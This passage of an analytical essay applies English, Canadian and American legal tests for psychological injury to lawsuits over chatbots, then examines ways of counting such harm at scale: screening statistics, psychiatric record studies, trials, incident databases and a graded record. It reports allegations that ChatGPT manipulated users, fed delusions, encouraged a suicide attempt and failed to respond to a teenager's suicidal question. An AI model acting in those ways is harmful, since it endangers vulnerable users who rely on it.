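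Mariah Hill and Garrett Works filed suits on 14 October 2026 alleging that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law, which represents both, says that Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and that Works wanted an authoritative source of information. It says they are recovering but have scars that "may never heal". Its announcement doesn't mention a hospital stay, a doctor's diagnosis, or how either of them coped at work or at home. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law expects the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

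Law360 reports that in July 2026, a California man already diagnosed with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT drove him deeper into intense delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes what appears to be the same suit and adds an allegation that the chatbot encouraged manic thinking and behaviour. The man's claims, including that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards, are still only allegations.

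### A suicide with no earlier diagnosis

Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father, Charbel, is suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law says Mathias was healthy, was at the top of his class and had no history of mental illness. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

According to the lawsuit, as The San Francisco Focal describes it, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and it introduced dark ideas about existence without being asked. In late March he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. His father alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

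Charbel Habib told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count is weak evidence of the boy's state of mind, since a philosophy student could easily use them as often. The question about killing himself is much stronger evidence.

OpenAI's main legal argument in the coordinated cases is that ChatGPT is a service, so the strict rules on defective products do not apply. If this argument succeeds, it would help the company in all of these suits, but it is unrelated to how badly anyone was hurt.

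### Fear and grief without a named illness

A person can also blame a chatbot for harm without having used it. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. In passages from her complaint quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, she says that he faked her company email address, contacted her former employers, disclosed private medical information and made explicit threats. She says that she had panic attacks, avoided public places, changed her routines and contact details, and lived in constant fear. At the worst point, she considered taking her own life to protect her family. The passages describe anxiety and distress but do not name a psychiatric illness.

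OpenAI had already suspended the man's account. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it suspended until a hearing on 6 May. The order was meant to prevent further harassment and did not decide whether the plaintiff could recover damages for the distress she had already suffered.

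The last case is Chen, who was overcome with grief when Doubao scrapped the feature behind the chatbot modelled on her ex-boyfriend. She described her experience to a journalist, not a court. The change followed new government rules meant to protect people like her from emotional dependence, so the company was at least partly complying with the law.

Other users have reacted similarly, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that Replika modified its emotional bonding features after users became distressed. In a far more serious case, one of their 18, a 35-year-old man developed "delusional grief" and became aggressive towards his family and the police when a chatbot service changed.

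### Results under the four tests

The table is based on the allegations being true and does not address whether the chatbot caused the harm or anybody was at fault. The entry for Mathias Habib covers only the weeks before he died, because his death is a grave harm under any sensible definition.

*Author's application of the tests to the reported facts. These are not court rulings.*

| Case | Severity (Canadian bodily harm) | Recognised psychiatric illness (*Chan-Fook*) | Expert proof (England) | Serious and prolonged impairment (*Saadati*) |
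|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | Yes | Probably, if his belief was a delusion and not just a mistake | Needs a psychiatrist's assessment | Probably |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Yes | Yes, if a psychiatrist confirms psychosis | Needs a psychiatrist's assessment | Probably, but the public account gives few details |
| Man with bipolar disorder | Yes | Yes, if his illness worsened | Easier, if he has earlier medical records | Probably |
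| Mathias Habib, before his death | Yes | Not shown | Very difficult | Not shown |
| Jane Doe | Yes | Not on the facts quoted | Fails unless an expert diagnoses an illness | Yes |
| Chen | Probably | Not shown | Fails unless an expert diagnoses an illness | Not shown |

The people in the reported cases probably all meet Canada's severity threshold, because the threshold is low and the least serious complaints seldom reach a court or a newspaper. The threshold would be more useful for sorting cases in a company's own records, where a user who was annoyed for ten minutes might appear beside one who stopped sleeping.

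### When a false belief is an illness

Whether Brooks meets the diagnostic threshold depends on why he believed in his formula. A man persuaded by a swindler to invest in a perpetual-motion machine has a false belief and may lose his savings, but he is not ill. Brooks might likewise have trusted a convincing source on a subject he didn't understand.

His messages to security experts could help a psychiatrist decide, because any sceptical reply would have tested his belief in a way that an agreeable chatbot could not. If he gave up the belief as soon as a competent person challenged it, he may only have been misled.

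The functional test doesn't depend on whether he was deluded or deceived. If the belief took over his life for weeks and led him to make bad decisions about money, his life was impaired either way. A court applying *Saadati* would still want evidence of what he stopped doing, and it might question whether a few weeks is "prolonged". He would meet the Canadian criminal test more easily.

Hill and Works may not be much easier cases than Brooks, despite the label "AI-induced psychosis", because the public evidence that they were ill consists mainly of their lawyers' description. A psychiatrist's confirmation that they had been psychotic would settle the diagnostic question.

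### The advantage of an existing diagnosis

The plaintiff with bipolar disorder has a recognised illness, but he had it before the events in his lawsuit, so the diagnosis alone would not meet the diagnostic threshold. He would need to show a new episode or a worsening of the illness.

He should find this easier to prove than Brooks would. If doctors were already treating him, they may have notes on his mood, sleep and medication from before he used ChatGPT heavily, which an expert could compare with his condition afterward. Brooks had no history of mental illness, so an expert may have few earlier records to use for comparison.

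Under the English proof rule, therefore, people with a long psychiatric history are likely to have the best evidence of an injury, while people who were well until recently may have almost none. But OpenAI could use the man's history to dispute causation, arguing that his illness would have worsened anyway. His evidence that the chatbot caused the injury may therefore be weaker, even though his evidence of the injury itself is stronger.

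If his suicide attempt injured him physically, the injury could count as bodily harm without any diagnosis in both England and Canada. A legal threshold for psychological harm would matter only for the rest of his claim.

### A grave risk that two tests could miss

Mathias Habib's case shows a weakness in both the diagnostic and the functional tests. According to his family, he had suicidal thoughts for about four weeks. Suicidal thoughts lasting that long are neither transient nor trifling, so a Canadian court could find psychological harm during this period. But suicidal thoughts are not in themselves a psychiatric illness, and nobody had diagnosed him with one.

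An English prosecutor would have to ask an expert to diagnose Mathias after his death, as in *R v D*, where the experts disagreed despite having a diary and years of medical records. The expert would have Mathias's chat logs, a police investigation and the memories of a family who had noticed nothing wrong. The absence of earlier symptoms supports his father's claim that something changed him, but it leaves a psychiatrist with less evidence for a diagnosis.

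The functional test could also have missed the harm. The reports describe a gifted boy with friends and several hobbies, and include no claim that he stopped going to school or withdrew from his family. A coder who asked only about missed classes, lost sleep and abandoned activities could have recorded no impairment a few days before he died.

Anyone using a functional test to count incidents should therefore treat suicidal thoughts as a separate reason to record harm, even when the user seems to be coping. If a user seriously asks a chatbot whether to end their life, and repeats the question or starts planning, that is enough to record harm even if the user's grades have not fallen. Not every passing dark thought would count as an injury.

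### The illness line and the stalking victim

Jane Doe's case is the clearest example of grave impairment that does not meet the diagnostic threshold. She changed how she lived, avoided public places and considered suicide. Any reasonable application of *Saadati* would treat this as serious, and she describes the harassment as sustained. But her panic, anxiety and fear are close to the states that Hobhouse excluded, however extreme, in *Chan-Fook*.

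A psychiatrist might well diagnose her with an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. Her symptoms resemble those of the women in *Ireland*, whose harasser conceded that they had suffered psychiatric damage, but OpenAI would have no reason to concede this. If a psychiatrist found that she was reacting normally to a terrifying situation, she would fail the English test.

The quoted passages don't name an illness, but that is weak evidence that she doesn't have one. Her lawyers wrote the complaint for a Californian court, where fear and disruption to her life are relevant without a diagnosis. English lawyers would probably have sent her to a psychiatrist before filing.

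Her case also shows why a definition of harm from chatbots should include harm to people other than the user. An incident log that recorded only her ex-boyfriend's delusions would omit her fear of going outside.

### The grieving user

Chen's grief over a chatbot modelled on an ex-boyfriend is the best candidate for a harm that meets the severity test even though many people would consider it fairly ordinary heartbreak, made worse by an app. Being overcome with grief interferes with comfort, and Canadian law does not require her to stop functioning. In *T.F.*, a court accepted strong negative emotions as bodily harm. How long her grief lasted is unclear, but on the reading in *JA* it could count even if it was brief, provided it was more than trifling.

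The other tests would probably exclude her. Under *Chan-Fook*, her grief is an ordinary emotion unless it is a sign of illness. Under *Saadati*, she lacks evidence about her daily life. Her heavy use and her payment for a replacement suggest strong attachment, but not that she stopped working, eating or seeing friends.

The 35-year-old man in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' collection reacted to a similar loss in a way that would probably meet every threshold if a psychiatrist agreed that he was delusional. The researchers used GPT-5 to label the outcomes of their cases, so their description is not a clinical finding. Still, the comparison with Chen is a good reason not to classify harm by its trigger, because a category such as "distress after a companion changed" could include both Chen's sadness and this man's dangerous breakdown.

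It may be reasonable to count Chen under a severity test, because she suffered and a regulator deciding how companies should withdraw companion chatbots would want to know how many people felt as she did. But adding her to the psychosis cases and publishing a single total for "serious psychological injuries" would be a mistake.

### American rules on emotional distress

In California and Florida, where the leading chatbot suits began, plaintiffs generally don't need a diagnosis to win damages for emotional distress, but other rules limit claims. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, intent to cause distress or reckless disregard of the chance of causing it, and severe distress as a result. Outrageous conduct means behaviour that a decent society would not tolerate, which is much worse than carelessness.

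A person can also seek damages for distress caused by negligence. Florida generally requires a physical impact or, without one, a physical injury brought on by the distress, though its courts have made exceptions. California's Supreme Court dropped the physical injury requirement in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). In California, the distress must be serious, meaning that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it. The defendant must also have owed the claimant a duty, because the state imposes no general duty to avoid causing others distress.

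California's standard jury instructions count fright, grief and humiliation as emotional distress, so they cover feelings that Hobhouse ruled out. The limit is what a reasonable person could cope with, a standard much like the person of ordinary fortitude in *Mustapha*. Jurors might readily accept that a reasonable person could not cope with what happened to Jane Doe, but they would probably be less sympathetic to Chen.

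Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability to proceed. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED) because none of the alleged conduct was the "type of outrageous conduct necessary to support an IIED claim" (quoted in MLex, *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide*, 2025).

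Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* describes this as the only claim that failed. Conway based that ruling on the companies' conduct and did not hold that the distress was too slight or that it needed a diagnosis. The negligence claim did not require her to decide whether a living user could recover for a purely psychiatric injury, because the injury at issue was a death. Her ruling therefore does not settle whether users can recover for emotional harm from chatbots.

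Garcia's case never reached trial, which might have tested more of these questions. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

Two organisations that had represented Garcia, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven of the first eight suits in the San Francisco proceeding. Their memorandum lists no separate claim for emotional distress. They may have left it out because of Conway's ruling, though negligence and product liability also suit complaints about a design better. Paul Hebert sued OpenAI in May 2026, and he says that using ChatGPT in 2025 harmed him psychologically. His claims do include intentional infliction of emotional distress, according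 to Tech Observer. He also objects to the "institutional silence" that followed, but a judge who agreed with Conway would probably require worse conduct than silence.

### What the San Francisco cases could decide

The February order paused challenges to the plaintiffs' pleadings until a trial judge took over the coordinated cases, which are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service could defeat the product-liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, but the plaintiffs would still have their negligence claims. In California's coordinated litigation over social media, where the alleged injuries included depression, anxiety and eating disorders, a judge ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. That ruling is encouraging for users with psychiatric injuries, but it decided only that the plaintiffs had pleaded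 a valid claim, which they would still have to prove to win damages.

Other cases have produced procedural rulings that are easy to mistake for decisions about injury. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. OpenAI wanted the state proceedings to go first, but the judge found "substantial doubt" that they would resolve every issue in the federal case, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

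The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 may not need to prove psychiatric injury. Their main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that the company made unfounded safety claims. The attorneys general cite delusions and suicides as evidence that the product was dangerous, but a false safety claim can be unlawful even if nobody who relied on it has been diagnosed.

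Brooks's suit is more likely to make a court decide whether a user can recover for psychological harm alone. Of the first eight cases in the San Francisco proceeding, only his has a summary that mentions neither a death nor suicidal thoughts. In their memorandum to the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs say that all eight cases involve serious physical and mental injuries, but their summary of his case describes only a delusional disorder.

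## Counting psychological harm across millions of users

Courts apply their thresholds to one person at a time, usually with evidence from both sides. Even with that evidence, the three experts in R v D could not agree about one woman. Nobody can repeat that process for a million chatbot users, most of whom have never complained.

Adding up court decisions would also give the wrong total. Suppose 100 users become depressed, and the evidence in each case suggests a 40 per cent chance that a chatbot caused it. A civil court should reject all 100 claims, since each is more likely to be wrong than right, but the best estimate is that chatbots caused about 40 of the illnesses. If the chance were 60 per cent, all 100 users would win, although about 40 of them would have become ill for other reasons. This more-likely-than-not rule is sensible for deciding who pays, but someone counting harm should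 add up the probabilities instead.

Court cases also don't show how many people were at risk, so the 33 lawsuits in the San Francisco proceeding could be the result of a dangerous product or just a very popular one.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), which covers more people than any other count, estimates that about 0.07 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the percentages can't be added together to get a total.

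Au Yeung and colleagues calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to roughly 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with possible suicidal plans. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the same percentages would now amount to at least 700,000 and 1.5 million people. But OpenAI has changed its models since 2025 and does not appear to have published newer percentages, so the old ones may no longer be accurate.

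A weekly figure is also hard to turn into an annual one. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people every week. We can't tell from the weekly percentages where in that range the total falls.

These estimates do not show how many users meet any of the legal thresholds, because they measure signs in text, not duration, impairment or illness. The figure for suicidal planning is the most useful of the three, since someone planning suicide is in danger whatever the diagnosis. However, it combines people who brought their suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT with any whose thoughts ChatGPT made worse.

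### Why a good screen finds mostly false cases

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that when a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 100 of a million users are in a psychotic episode, and a company screens everyone's messages. The screen flags 90 per cent of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity).

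| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The screen flags 10,089 people, fewer than one in 100 of whom are ill. It misses only ten people who are ill, but reporting every flag as a case would overstate the number of cases a hundredfold.

A statistician who knew the screen's error rates could still recover the right total. The screen flags 1 per cent of healthy users and 90 per cent of ill ones, so each true case adds 0.89 to the expected number of flags:

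true cases = (flagged users − 1% of all users) ÷ 0.89 = (10,089 − 10,000) ÷ 0.89 = 100

This correction works for the total but can't identify which of the flagged users are ill. A small error in the assumed specificity also changes the estimate greatly. If the specificity is really 98.9 per cent, the screen will flag about 11,089 people. A statistician who assumes it is 99 per cent will then calculate about 1,220 true cases instead of 100, or about twelve times the real number.

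A screen with 99 per cent specificity would flag at least 1 per cent of users. OpenAI reported 0.07 per cent, so its method must be far more specific or must correct for its errors. Its announcement gives neither a sensitivity nor a specificity for its estimates. A screen that wrongly flagged seven healthy users in every 10,000 would produce the entire 0.07 per cent without finding any true cases. Some ChatGPT users do have psychosis, so that is surely not what happened, but the published figures can't rule out a large error in either direction.

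Human reviewers could remove many of the false cases. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,089 users flagged out of only a million would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Reviewers who see only the messages would also have the same problems with chat logs as a psychiatrist.

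### What psychiatric records contain

Psychiatric records are a better source on illness because a clinician has at least seen the patient. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University searched the records of 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

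The words appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for companionship or a kind of talk therapy.

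The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of the total, the same percentage OpenAI gives for psychosis and mania. The match is a coincidence, because the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and OpenAI's is a share of ordinary users in a week. The Danish researchers warned against treating their number as a rate, since staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributes part of their increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

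The Danish count also has no diagnostic threshold for the harm itself. The patients were receiving psychiatric care, but the researchers included any sign that a chatbot might have contributed to symptoms, even nonspecific stress.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter criterion. It searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026, and counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had, according to their notes, made their psychosis worse. It found 28, or 0.013 per cent of the patients searched. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, so counting every psychotic patient who mentioned AI would have at least doubled the total.

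All 28 patients in the main group meet the diagnostic threshold, although their diagnoses don't establish that a chatbot was responsible. The researchers classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases, as the object of the delusion in six, and as a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The researchers suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. The difference may also arise because clinicians ask new patients more about their daily habits.

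Bergson and colleagues think their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two percentages have different denominators, as in the Danish coincidence. Comparing the two records studies makes more sense. The Danish share is about five times the American one, but counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions lowers it to 0.02 per cent, fairly close to the American 0.013. Most of the difference may therefore come from what the studies counted rather than from how patients in the two countries fared.

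### Controlled trials

Records and chat logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Randomised trials can, because researchers assign products to participants at random, but so far these trials have mostly measured mild effects.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so something else, such as a bad month at work, could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. Average loneliness fell slightly over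 the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was the reason.

A larger British experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), randomised the chatbot's personality. It altered a model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder in small steps. In one group, 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked to a version only once. People with the warmer versions reported about six points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Over the month, the warmer versions became less engaging, but the sadness at parting grew. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

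Other trials have found benefits or no effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they used a purpose-built wellbeing app, but those who used it improved faster. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial that is otherwise very critical of AI therapy, cites a 2025 trial in which a chatbot called Therabot significantly reduced depressive symptoms compared with people on a waiting list. These results are encouraging for products that experts design for mental health, but they are weak evidence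 about general assistants.

The two largest trials used questionnaires rather than diagnoses, and a six-point rise in sadness at the end of a chat would not by itself meet any of the legal thresholds. The problematic-use scale in Fang and colleagues' study comes closest to a functional threshold because it covers compulsive use with bad consequences for a person's life. However, an average score on that scale cannot be used to count the people whose lives suffered.

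The trials are also far too small to detect rare, severe harm. If a chatbot made one user in 10,000 psychotic within a month, we would expect 0.2 cases among the 2,028 people in the British experiment's daily group. Even if none of them became psychotic, the true risk could be as high as about one in 700 at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would be roughly 1.5 million people among a billion users. Participants chatted for only a few minutes a day. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas Allan Brooks reportedly spent more than 300 hours with chatbots.

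### Counting news reports

Incident databases collect news stories about harm from AI, and their totals have risen quickly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched two of them for American conversations about suicide or self-harm in which an AI system had encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. It found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

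Most of this almost tenfold rise came from duplicate entries and general stories about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The other source, the AI Incident Database, had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from two general stories, one of which was about OpenAI's own estimate of how many of its users were suicidal. A single company announcement can therefore add more to the total than all the individual cases in the database.

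Something similar happened to the Danish study. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, records the study itself as an incident, combining 38 patients into one entry. It states that chatbot use had "directly led" to worsening conditions and even suicides, a causal claim the Danish researchers had expressly avoided.

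To reach their own conclusion, Mengesha and colleagues separate harm from exposure, the number of opportunities for it to happen, rather than relying on these counts. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 per cent to estimates of all American chatbot users and calculated that conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60 per cent to about a third. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", though its probability in their model was only 59 per cent once they allowed for uncertainty.

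The direction seems plausible, but the totals are probably too high. The researchers took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. They also had to assume that a percentage measured in 2025 applied to 2024 and to other companies' chatbots.

Their count measures how chatbots behaved, so it does not use a threshold for psychological harm. A user may ignore a terrible reply. Simulations have the same limit. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used a language model to grade chatbots' replies to simulated users in crisis, and 37 per cent of the replies were graded as making the situation worse. This is useful for testing a product, but no real person was at risk in those conversations.

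### Cases that would have happened anyway

Some chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. If we assume, for illustration, a base rate of 25 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year (real rates vary with age and place), we would expect 250,000 new cases a year among a billion users, or about 4,800 a week. Many of these people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they became ill, and some would have told it about their delusions. Journalists could therefore find thousands of sincere and alarming stories even if chatbots had caused none of the illnesses.

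Epidemiologists deal with this by calculating excess cases:

excess cases = observed cases − expected cases

In a region with a million chatbot users, we would expect 250 new cases a year at the assumed rate. If doctors diagnosed 280, the excess would be 30.

The result depends heavily on the expected number. Young adults are more likely than older people to develop psychosis, and Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data indicating that 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. If the region's users are mostly young and their normal rate is 40 per 100,000, we should expect 400 cases, and 280 would be 120 fewer than expected. Even if the true average is 250, chance alone would produce 280 or more cases in about one year in 30.

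The observed and expected cases must also meet the same definition, so researchers shouldn't subtract a base rate of first diagnoses from a total that includes relapses. But counting only first diagnoses misses people like the 11 patients in Bergson and colleagues' study who had been psychotic before. To include them, researchers would need a separate base rate for relapses among people with an existing illness, and relapse rates vary much more from patient to patient.

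Excess cases measure the net effect. If chatbots caused 50 cases in the region and prevented 20 by persuading people to get help early, the excess would be 30. A regulator might accept this figure, even though the 50 people whom chatbots made ill would not.

We also can't tell from an excess of 30 cases which patients the chatbots affected. If we know nothing else about the 280 patients, each has about an 11 per cent chance of being one of the extra cases. None of them could prove causation in court on that evidence alone, even though the best estimate is that chatbots harmed 30 of them.

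### The same users under different thresholds

The choice of threshold can change a count as much as any real trend. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed people with experience of mental health problems who said that an AI chatbot had already affected them badly. Of the 290 experiences they analysed, 51 per cent had interfered with daily activities. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28 per cent of cases, and up to a year or more in 8 per cent. Anyone counting self-reported harm would therefore get 290, while someone who required interference with daily life, as a functional threshold does, would get about 148, and fewer still if it also had to be serious and prolonged. (Everyone in the survey had to have had a bad experience, so the results can't show how common such experiences are.)

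Now suppose that 1,000 users tell a company that its chatbot caused them distress. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Rule for counting | Users counted |
|---|---|
| The user reports distress | 1,000 |
| The distress was more than merely transient or trifling | 700 |
| It seriously impaired the user's life for at least two weeks | 250 |
| The user has a recognised illness, and a psychiatrist examined everyone | 200 |
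| The user has a recognised illness that a doctor has already diagnosed | 80 |

Counting self-reported distress overstates harm because it includes 300 people with trivial complaints. Counting existing diagnoses leaves out 120 people who are ill but have not seen a doctor, as well as people whose lives were severely disrupted without an illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who withdraw from other people, lose sleep or go through a "spiritual awakening", which can be profoundly destabilising but which psychiatry does not recognise as a mental illness.

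Counting only diagnosed users is the strictest rule, but not necessarily the most accurate. It can miss most of the people a chatbot harmed, and it can include many it didn't harm, because some of the 80 diagnosed users would have become ill anyway.

### A graded record

Recording these judgments separately in a database removes the need to choose one threshold in advance. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest monitoring mental health harms from AI as regulators monitor the side effects of medicines, and want clinicians to agree on criteria for identifying cases. Until clinicians agree, a record with four fields could hold most of the relevant information. Coders should be able to mark any field "unknown".

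- Severity: *trivial*; *mild*, for distress with little effect on daily life; *serious*, for a marked limitation lasting two weeks or for serious suicidal thoughts; or *grave*, for a suicide attempt, a death or another danger to life.
- Diagnosis: *not assessed*, *assessed with no illness found*, or *recognised illness*. A person who has never seen a psychiatrist belongs in a different category from one whom a psychiatrist has found to be well.
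- Quality of evidence that the harm occurred: *one account*, *corroborated* by a relative or documents, or *clinical record*.
- Strength of the causal link: *unlikely*, *possible*, if the timing fits but other causes could explain the harm, or *probable*, if there is specific evidence that the chatbot contributed. Such evidence might be a chat log in which the chatbot introduced the delusion, or symptoms that eased when the user stopped.

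Each entry would also need a note of what the chatbot did and a way to recognise duplicates, so that five news stories about one person aren't counted as five cases. Bergson and colleagues' categories, such as amplifier and catalyst, could describe the chatbot's role.

The next table applies the record to four people. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one of them and presents the chatbot as one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause.

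| Person | Severity | Diagnosis | Evidence | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, after her bad night | Trivial | Not assessed | One account | Possible |
| The woman who feared her colleagues for three weeks | Serious | Not assessed | Corroborated, if her employer confirms the absence | Possible |
| The patient in the case report | Serious | Recognised illness | Clinical record | Probable, as a contributor |
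| A user flagged by an automatic screen | Unknown | Not assessed | Unknown, since the messages may be fiction | Unknown |

A lawyer looking for cases that might succeed in England could count only the database entries with a recognised illness. A safety team could use the same database to count every serious or grave entry with at least a possible causal link, including the case of the woman who feared her colleagues. If psychiatrists later recognised a chatbot-use disorder, researchers could review the old entries so that the new diagnosis didn't create a false jump in the trend.

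### What the extra detail costs

A graded record takes longer to fill in than a yes-or-no one. If a yes-or-no decision takes three minutes and a graded entry takes fifteen, 1,000 reports take 50 hours under a single cut-off and 250 hours under the graded system. A small charity that runs an incident database could end up recording far fewer cases.

More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. Even with clinical notes to work from, the raters in Bergson and colleagues' study agreed on only 86 per cent of patients when sorting them into three groups, and on 83 per cent when classifying the chatbot's role. If two coders agree nine times out of ten on each of four fields, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on the whole record only about two-thirds of the time. Replacing the fields with a single yes-or-no decision wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because coders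 would still have to consider severity, evidence and cause, and might weigh them differently without anyone noticing.

Detailed data can also make people identifiable. Danish law prevented Østergaard and his colleagues from describing their 38 cases precisely, and they withheld the exact number in any category with fewer than five patients. The four fields above allow 108 combinations even without "unknown", so in a database of a few dozen cases most combinations would be empty, and many of the others would contain one identifiable person. Publishers would have to combine categories, which would lose some of the detail the coders recorded.

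A single cut-off is good enough for following a trend, and it is the only realistic option for screening millions of conversations. For reports that a human reads anyway, the graded record seems worth the extra time, especially if coders rate the severity of every report and complete the other fields only for serious and grave ones. If a quarter of 1,000 reports are serious or grave, and rating severity takes three minutes per report, this reduces coding time from 250 hours to about 100.

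The graded record is also easier to abuse. A company could publish only the diagnosed cases with a probable causal link, while a campaigner could use the same database to add up every report of distress. Whoever runs the database should therefore choose one main total before looking at the results and publish it every year beside the number of users. That total could be, for example, the number of serious or grave cases with corroborated or clinical evidence and at least a possible causal link.
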